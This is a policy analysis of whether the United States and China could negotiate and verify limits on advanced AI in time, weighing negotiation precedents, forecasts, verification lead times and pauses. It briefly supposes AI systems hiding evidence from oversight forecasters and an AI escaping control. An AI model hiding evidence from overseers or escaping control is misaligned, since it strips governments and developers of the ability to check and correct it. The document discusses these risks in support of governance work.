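The institute's researchers admit that this would mean giving up useful technology and the United States' lead, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They say the political will doesn't exist yet, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them.

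The break-even risk in the example above was 20%, so a 10% risk isn't enough. It would be enough if leaders considered the disaster at least four times as bad as winning was good. Most people would surely say that about extinction, so the harder part is convincing leaders that the risk really is 10%. The institute's proposal for a staged agreement, starting with transparency, is partly a way to begin before they are convinced.

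### Would a halt require near-certain doom?

Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects the safety movement's outlook, thinks a halt could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. Ash argues that countries can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building superintelligence and using it would be the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual cooperation between the United States and China brings the highest growth in a one-off game, but that the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

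*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers Ash with a simple formula. If winning is worth W, doom costs D and nothing changes when both hold back, then a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same when the chance of doom exceeds:

W / (W + D)

The 50% threshold is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival.

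But how bad it would be to lose does matter once a country suspects its rival of cheating. Suppose there is a 20% chance of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back as long as it thinks the rival is less than 56% likely to be racing in secret. If losing is five times as bad, the limit drops to 29%. Ash's fear of a winner-takes-all race therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes verification more important.

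### If there are decades left

Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 could reasonably think there is time for ordinary diplomacy. That is fourteen years away, longer than the two rounds of SALT took together. Governments could begin with a hotline, then agree on tests, and leave limits until they know more. But they would have little reason to start while the danger seemed distant.

Few people who expect long timelines have made this case in detail. Sarah Kreps comes close in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and favoured voluntary, gradual steps toward transparency over a rigid treaty. But Kreps also thinks a long wait is dangerous, because governments that can't tell how far their rivals have got may misjudge them. On this view, fast progress would be safer than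 slow progress if governments could observe it more easily.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He sees the speed itself as the danger, because developers can gain by cutting corners, and he wants safety standards to be adopted and verified globally soon.

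### No forecast by arrival date

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of an agreement conditional on when transformative AI arrives. Metaculus does have forecasts of when AI will arrive conditional on restraint. Twelve people expected AI able to develop AI software in April 2027 if the United States didn't restrict computing power before 2026, and in July 2028 if it did. Another 15 expected AGI in April 2028, or in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities first. Neither restriction happened, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts that assumed one.

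These groups thought that restraint would delay AI by one to two years. Such a delay would make it harder to interpret any forecast of how the chance of an agreement depends on when AI arrives. Forecasters might say that an agreement is likelier if transformative AI comes in 2040 than if it comes in 2030. That could be because governments cooperate when they have more time, or only because an agreement would itself cause the delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* gives an extreme example of such a delay. It recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

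Another substitute is to look at forecasts from people who already expect AI soon. That scenario put the chance of something like its US–China slowdown at 5–20%, though Kokotajlo has already revised this estimate, according to Lawfare. The original range is close to two Metaculus forecasts from June 2026, made by larger groups less committed to short timelines. These gave a 9% chance of limits before 2029 and a 5% chance, based on 110 forecasters, of a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. The outcomes and deadlines differ, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that people who expect AI soon are much more hopeful about an agreement.

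### Governments act on what they believe

"If timelines are short" can mean that transformative AI will arrive soon or that governments think it will. Only the belief can affect their willingness to negotiate. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Kreps and Brundage, similarly argues that a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears a breakthrough, even if none is near.

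Official beliefs about AI timelines can change quickly. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, as saying that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it the following year. The study itself considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

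A forecast can change a great deal depending on whether it assumes that timelines are short or that governments believe they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement has a 30% chance if both governments believe timelines are short and a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose also that if timelines are short, there is a 60% chance that both will realise it in time, and if they are long, there is a 20% chance that both will wrongly believe they are short. An agreement then has a 22% chance if timelines are short and a 14% chance if they are long. That difference is eight percentage points, compared with 20 between governments that both believe timelines are short and those that don't.

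Both governments also have to believe that racing is dangerous, which doesn't follow from believing that advanced AI is close. In 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, and Washington agreed to a hotline with Beijing, but Trump still opposed limits on development. Belief in short timelines probably makes governments more willing to talk and to warn each other of accidents. It could plausibly do anything from halving to doubling the chance that they agree to limit development, depending mostly on whether leaders come to fear their own AI as much as their rival's.

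## Could an agreement be reached before AI has decisive capabilities?

Governments that come to fear advanced AI could still run out of time to negotiate limits on it. The United States and China would need a working agreement before AI has *decisive capabilities*, meaning that other countries could no longer hold the AI's owner, or the AI itself, to any agreement.

### Signed, in force and working

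After leaders sign an agreement, it still has to take effect, and each side has to be able to check on the other. These steps can be years apart. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Its inspectors started work soon afterwards.

That gap of more than four years would probably be shorter for a US–China agreement, because it would need two ratifications and the convention needed 65. Verification can also start before an agreement takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, but the commission that governments set up in 1996 to prepare for it runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

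The Metaculus treaty forecasts cover only signature and membership, so the 25% baseline for 2035 includes futures in which both countries have joined a treaty but no inspector has yet visited a data centre.

### Guest's 40%

Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate of how long diplomacy would take is still the most detailed. It concerns the demanding agreement described earlier, which combines a ban on dangerous training runs with close inspection.

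Guest assumed that policy elites and the public in both countries had already had a risk awareness moment, after which measures that require sacrifice become possible. Guest also assumed that advocates would push hard for the agreement, with at least ten full-time specialists working mainly on it, and would be willing to lose some credibility over it.

On those assumptions, Guest thought the most promising route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate with China. Guest gave a 60% chance that they would reach this informal agreement. Guest expected them to accept by then that the risks were high, but thought they might distrust China or refuse to give up useful training runs. If they did agree, Guest gave a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow, with verification the most likely obstacle. Together, these estimates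 imply about a 40% chance of serious talks (60% × 70% = 42%).

Guest defines serious talks as ones that would eventually produce an agreement if no catastrophe or point of no return came first. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk from advanced AI. So the 40% is the chance of success with unlimited time, and a deadline can only lower it.

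The 60% and 70% estimates came from introspection. Guest looked for data on how often proposed agreements get made and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. In 2026, the US negotiated the incident channel directly with China. Guest had given direct talks a 30% chance of being the most workable format, compared with 50% for starting with the allies.

### Five precedents and an average of four and a half years

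Guest had more evidence for estimating how long the talks would last. The estimate starts from five groups of past agreements, each with a weight.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average time | Period that Guest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian strategic arms control | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
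| Richer countries' nuclear safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to safeguards in force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96 = 4.54, or about 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for two-fifths of the total. Excluding them and scaling up the other weights to add to 100% lowers the average to 3.3 years.

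There is a decent case for dropping these agreements. Guest timed them until they took effect, while the other four groups are timed only to signature. Most of the countries involved were also under no pressure to hurry. But these are the agreements that let inspectors into sensitive facilities, as an AI agreement would have to. A forecaster estimating the time to working verification might give them more weight.

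Guest then cut the 4.5 years to about four, with a range of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would negotiate faster than usual, although they might also stall while they learned which safety measures worked. Guest also thought the talks would go a little slower because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many weapons, but that drafting proposals in advance would speed them up a little.

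All five groups contain only agreements that governments completed. The nuclear freeze that the superpowers failed to agree in 1964 isn't in the average.

### Running the two clocks

To estimate the chance of finishing in time from these numbers, suppose the talks have a median length of four years, with a 5% chance of taking less than two years and a 5% chance of taking more than eight.

This is an added assumption. Guest defines a 90% range as how far Guest's own best guess might move after more research, and real negotiations could vary more or less than that. Guest also mentions imagining a roughly lognormal distribution, a bell-shaped curve stretched towards long durations, which fits the reading used here. Guest never calculated the chance of an agreement in time.

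| Years from risk awareness to decisive capabilities | Chance that serious talks finish in time | Chance of a signed agreement in time (multiplied by 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |

Guest's three-year figure happens to match the earlier estimate of a 10% chance of limits within three years of an AI incident. But Guest's estimate is more pessimistic, because it assumes that both countries are already very worried, and many incidents wouldn't worry them that much.

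Any delay after signature lowers the chance of success. Guest was about 70% confident that both countries would be following the agreement, at least informally, within six months of signature. If six years are available, a six-month delay lowers the chance of success from 33% to 31%, and a delay as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lowers it to 1%.

The choice of precedent matters just as much. Governments agreed the test ban nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis and two conventions five months after Chernobyl. Someone who expects frightened governments to move that fast again might choose a median of one year. Dropping the safeguards agreements and making the same adjustments as Guest gives a median of about three years, while relying on the safeguards agreements alone gives 9.4 years. The next table changes only the median and keeps the shape of the distribution.

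| Years available | Median of 1 year | Median of 3 years | Median of 4 years | Median of 9.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 38% | 7% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| 6 | 40% | 38% | 33% | 6% |

If three years are available, the chance of reaching an agreement in time ranges from almost nothing to 40%. The past agreements that were reached quickly are the least like Guest's agreement, because governments either promised very little or were finishing talks that had begun years earlier.

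### When does the capability clock run out?

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. In a simple model from METR, AI automates more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. If both countries had a risk awareness moment at the end of 2026, Guest's four-year median would give a 2% chance of a signed agreement by the end of 2028, two years later, and a 33% chance by the end of 2032, six years later.

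There might be more time than that, because automated research is not yet a decisive capability. IFP notes that automated research might only keep AI improving at its current rate.

The start of talks and the arrival of decisive AI are also linked. If a banking failure makes governments aware of the risks in 2027, they could have years to negotiate. If they become frightened only in 2030, by a system that can already run a research laboratory, they may have months. Forecasters who treat the two events as independent will therefore tend to be too optimistic. However, a badly frightened government could restrict its own developers at once, which would give diplomats more time.

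### The Bristol follow-up

Guest left it to others to compare the time an agreement would take with the time available. A 2023 report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre did so, and its best guess was at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to implement Guest's agreement before it stopped being useful.

The Bristol report estimated a 44% chance that policy elites in the United States were already having a risk awareness moment, and a 57% chance that those in China were. In a separate scenario where concern was still building, it gave a 60% chance of such a moment by 2026. It used Guest's figure of four years for the talks, although its author had first guessed one to two, and added six to twelve months to get oversight running. On these figures, a risk awareness moment in 2026 would lead to a working agreement in about 2031.

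The Bristol estimate depended heavily on when transformative AI would arrive. The report took its dates from a review of published forecasts, which gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. The author was sceptical of the early dates and favoured the middle of the range. An agreement working by 2031 would be fourteen years early if transformative AI arrived in 2045, but a year late if it arrived in 2030. Since 2030 no longer looks like an extreme forecast, the Bristol estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

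The figure is also only the chance that there is enough time for an agreement. Governments might still not negotiate seriously, and multiplying by Guest's 40% chance that they would gives a 16% chance of both.

### Getting to a signature faster

An executive agreement is the simplest way for the United States to save time, because the president can make one without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that an AI agreement would start out as something less formal than a treaty. An executive agreement saves time on ratification but not on negotiation, and a later president could drop it more easily than a treaty. China would know that and might offer less in return.

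Governments could also agree in stages and start before they are ready for limits. Scher and colleagues sketch one such path, which they describe as hypothetical:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before very large training runs.
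3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They put the full agreement into force.

In two further stages, governments would solve the safety problems and then develop superintelligence carefully.

Judged by this scheme, the two governments had made a patchy start by December 2026. The incident channel that Wu reported belongs to the second stage, and the understanding on military AI that Udinmwen described resembles part of the first. The governments had not announced any exchange of reports or notice of training runs. These two measures would be the best signs of progress, since both would give inspectors something to check later.

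Stages let governments act while they still disagree about the danger, but they can also use up the time left before AI has decisive capabilities. If each of the first three stages took eighteen months, limits would arrive after four and a half years, which is no faster than Guest's average.

### Limits that wait for a forecast

Two governments that disagree about timelines could sign an agreement whose limits apply only when the danger is close. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a domestic system of this kind. A public agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasting models and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if development went ahead as planned.

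When the probability crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a prediction-market contract. For example, forecasters might estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a GPT-7 model by June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards.

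Abaluck doesn't propose an international version, but one would appeal to governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those that think the danger is decades away would give up little by signing, because they would expect the limits not to take effect for a long time, while those that think it is near would get the limits they want if they turned out to be right.

The obstacle is that Chinese developers would have to open their research to forecasting models that Washington also trusted, and American developers would have to open theirs to models that Beijing also trusted. Abaluck proposes running the models in sealed facilities that release only probabilities and confidential records for regulators. That might satisfy an American company worried about a competitor, but probably not a government worried about spies. Developers, or their AI systems, might also hide evidence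 from the forecasters.

Accuracy is another problem. In June 2026 the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so Abaluck would add human superforecasters until the models matched them. Even good forecasts of a disaster would be hard to score, because a pause that works prevents the event. A country that lost money during the pause could then call the forecast a false alarm. Abaluck would test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to disasters.

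A trigger could instead depend on what developers are doing. IFP recommends setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and chips into safety work or commercial products. This response is milder than a pause and would still allow AI to improve much faster than it does now. IFP also wants the US to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

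### Could anyone check compliance yet?

A ready text helps only if the parties can verify compliance with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology, governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, they would install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run checks without exposing private data.

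*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives rough lead times, estimated in late 2024:

| Method | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately, given access |
| Software recognises permitted work from chips' power use and communications | Under 2 years to develop |
| Secure processors and tamper-proof cases added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
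| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including time to replace older chips |
| Chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

Engineers can work on verification equipment while diplomats negotiate. If the talks take four years, equipment that takes one to three years needn't delay an agreement, provided that work on it begins when the talks do. If the talks take five months, the equipment won't be ready, and the governments will have only visiting inspectors to enforce the agreement they sign. Short timelines leave room only for fast talks, so early work on verification is most valuable if timelines are short.

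Work on verification technology was still at an early stage in 2026. In August, IFP recommended that the United States set up a consortium to prototype the technology, build test sites for it, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre.

Inspectors might also miss hidden facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Outsiders may be able to find smaller facilities, but nobody has established how small. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster just above that limit would have about 1/600 of the computing power of the facility in the analysis, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings.

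*How to Catch a GPU* also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do, and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one researcher thinks good preparation could make AI verification no harder than nuclear arms control was, while another thinks the institutions may take "years or decades" to build.

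Limits on computing power would be easier to check than limits on what AI can do. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), AI capabilities were still growing faster than testers' ability to measure them. Testers might catch up if an agreement slowed the development of the most advanced AI. This is a reason to start with even a crude cap on computing power and refine it later.

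### Buying time for the talks

Slowing AI development improves the chance of an agreement in time as much as speeding up diplomacy does. With Guest's four-year median and three years available, a one-year mutual pause would raise that chance from 10% to 20%. Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days, used once, would raise it to about 12%. A pause matters less when there is already plenty of time, and going from six years to seven adds only about three percentage points.

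Governments could pause AI development while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, when talks on a test ban began. Nobody verified the moratorium, which lasted almost three years. It collapsed during a period of bad relations, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, two years before the countries signed a test ban treaty. Guest suggests that governments might similarly apply parts of an AI agreement during the talks to show good faith.

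IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. Tighter controls would slow China's progress, but not that of the American companies most likely to reach decisive capabilities first. They could also damage the relations that make talks possible.

### How long would a pause hold?

An agreement signed in time could still fail before anyone has made advanced AI safe, because cheating gets faster as computing power grows. In Gan's model, inspectors who took ten months to catch a secret advance would be in time at the start of a pause but too late a year in, when the cheating country would need only 8.6 months to reach the paused frontier.

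In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep paying for monitoring for about 19 months. That rises to 25.5 months if each verifies that the other is matching its safety research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the two countries agree in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. That leaves six years to get verification working, but the five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 19 months in Gan's example. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact limit means little, but a long pause would still need better or cheaper monitoring as it went on.

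Governments will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight earlier agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most explain only how a country may withdraw.

For AI, it recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties can't accept those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse. A country could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, and is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one.

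Scher and colleagues want a much firmer commitment. Their draft has no end date, and before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would make the agreement more durable but harder to sign. A government unsure about the danger could accept a five-year limit much more easily than one that might last for decades, so the weaker terms may be worth taking when time is short.

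### If the agreement comes late

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. It was too late to prevent a nuclear arms race, but about 190 states joined and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. An AI agreement that came after one country had gained decisive capabilities could still help keep them from spreading, restrict how that country used them, or share the economic gains. But the other countries would be relying on its goodwill, since by definition they couldn't enforce the terms. If the AI had escaped control, an agreement between governments would do very little.

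A late agreement has better prospects if dangerous systems exist but remain in a few data centres. Governments would then need to monitor every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the model weights inside a few closely watched sites, and warns that this may be the only chance to monitor how people use such a system. Copies of stolen or published weights could run anywhere. Security that can stop the most capable state hackers could take many years to build, so governments would have to start long before they knew whether they would need it.

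Even a short pause late in the race might be worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts it to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. But these reductions assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. If each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.
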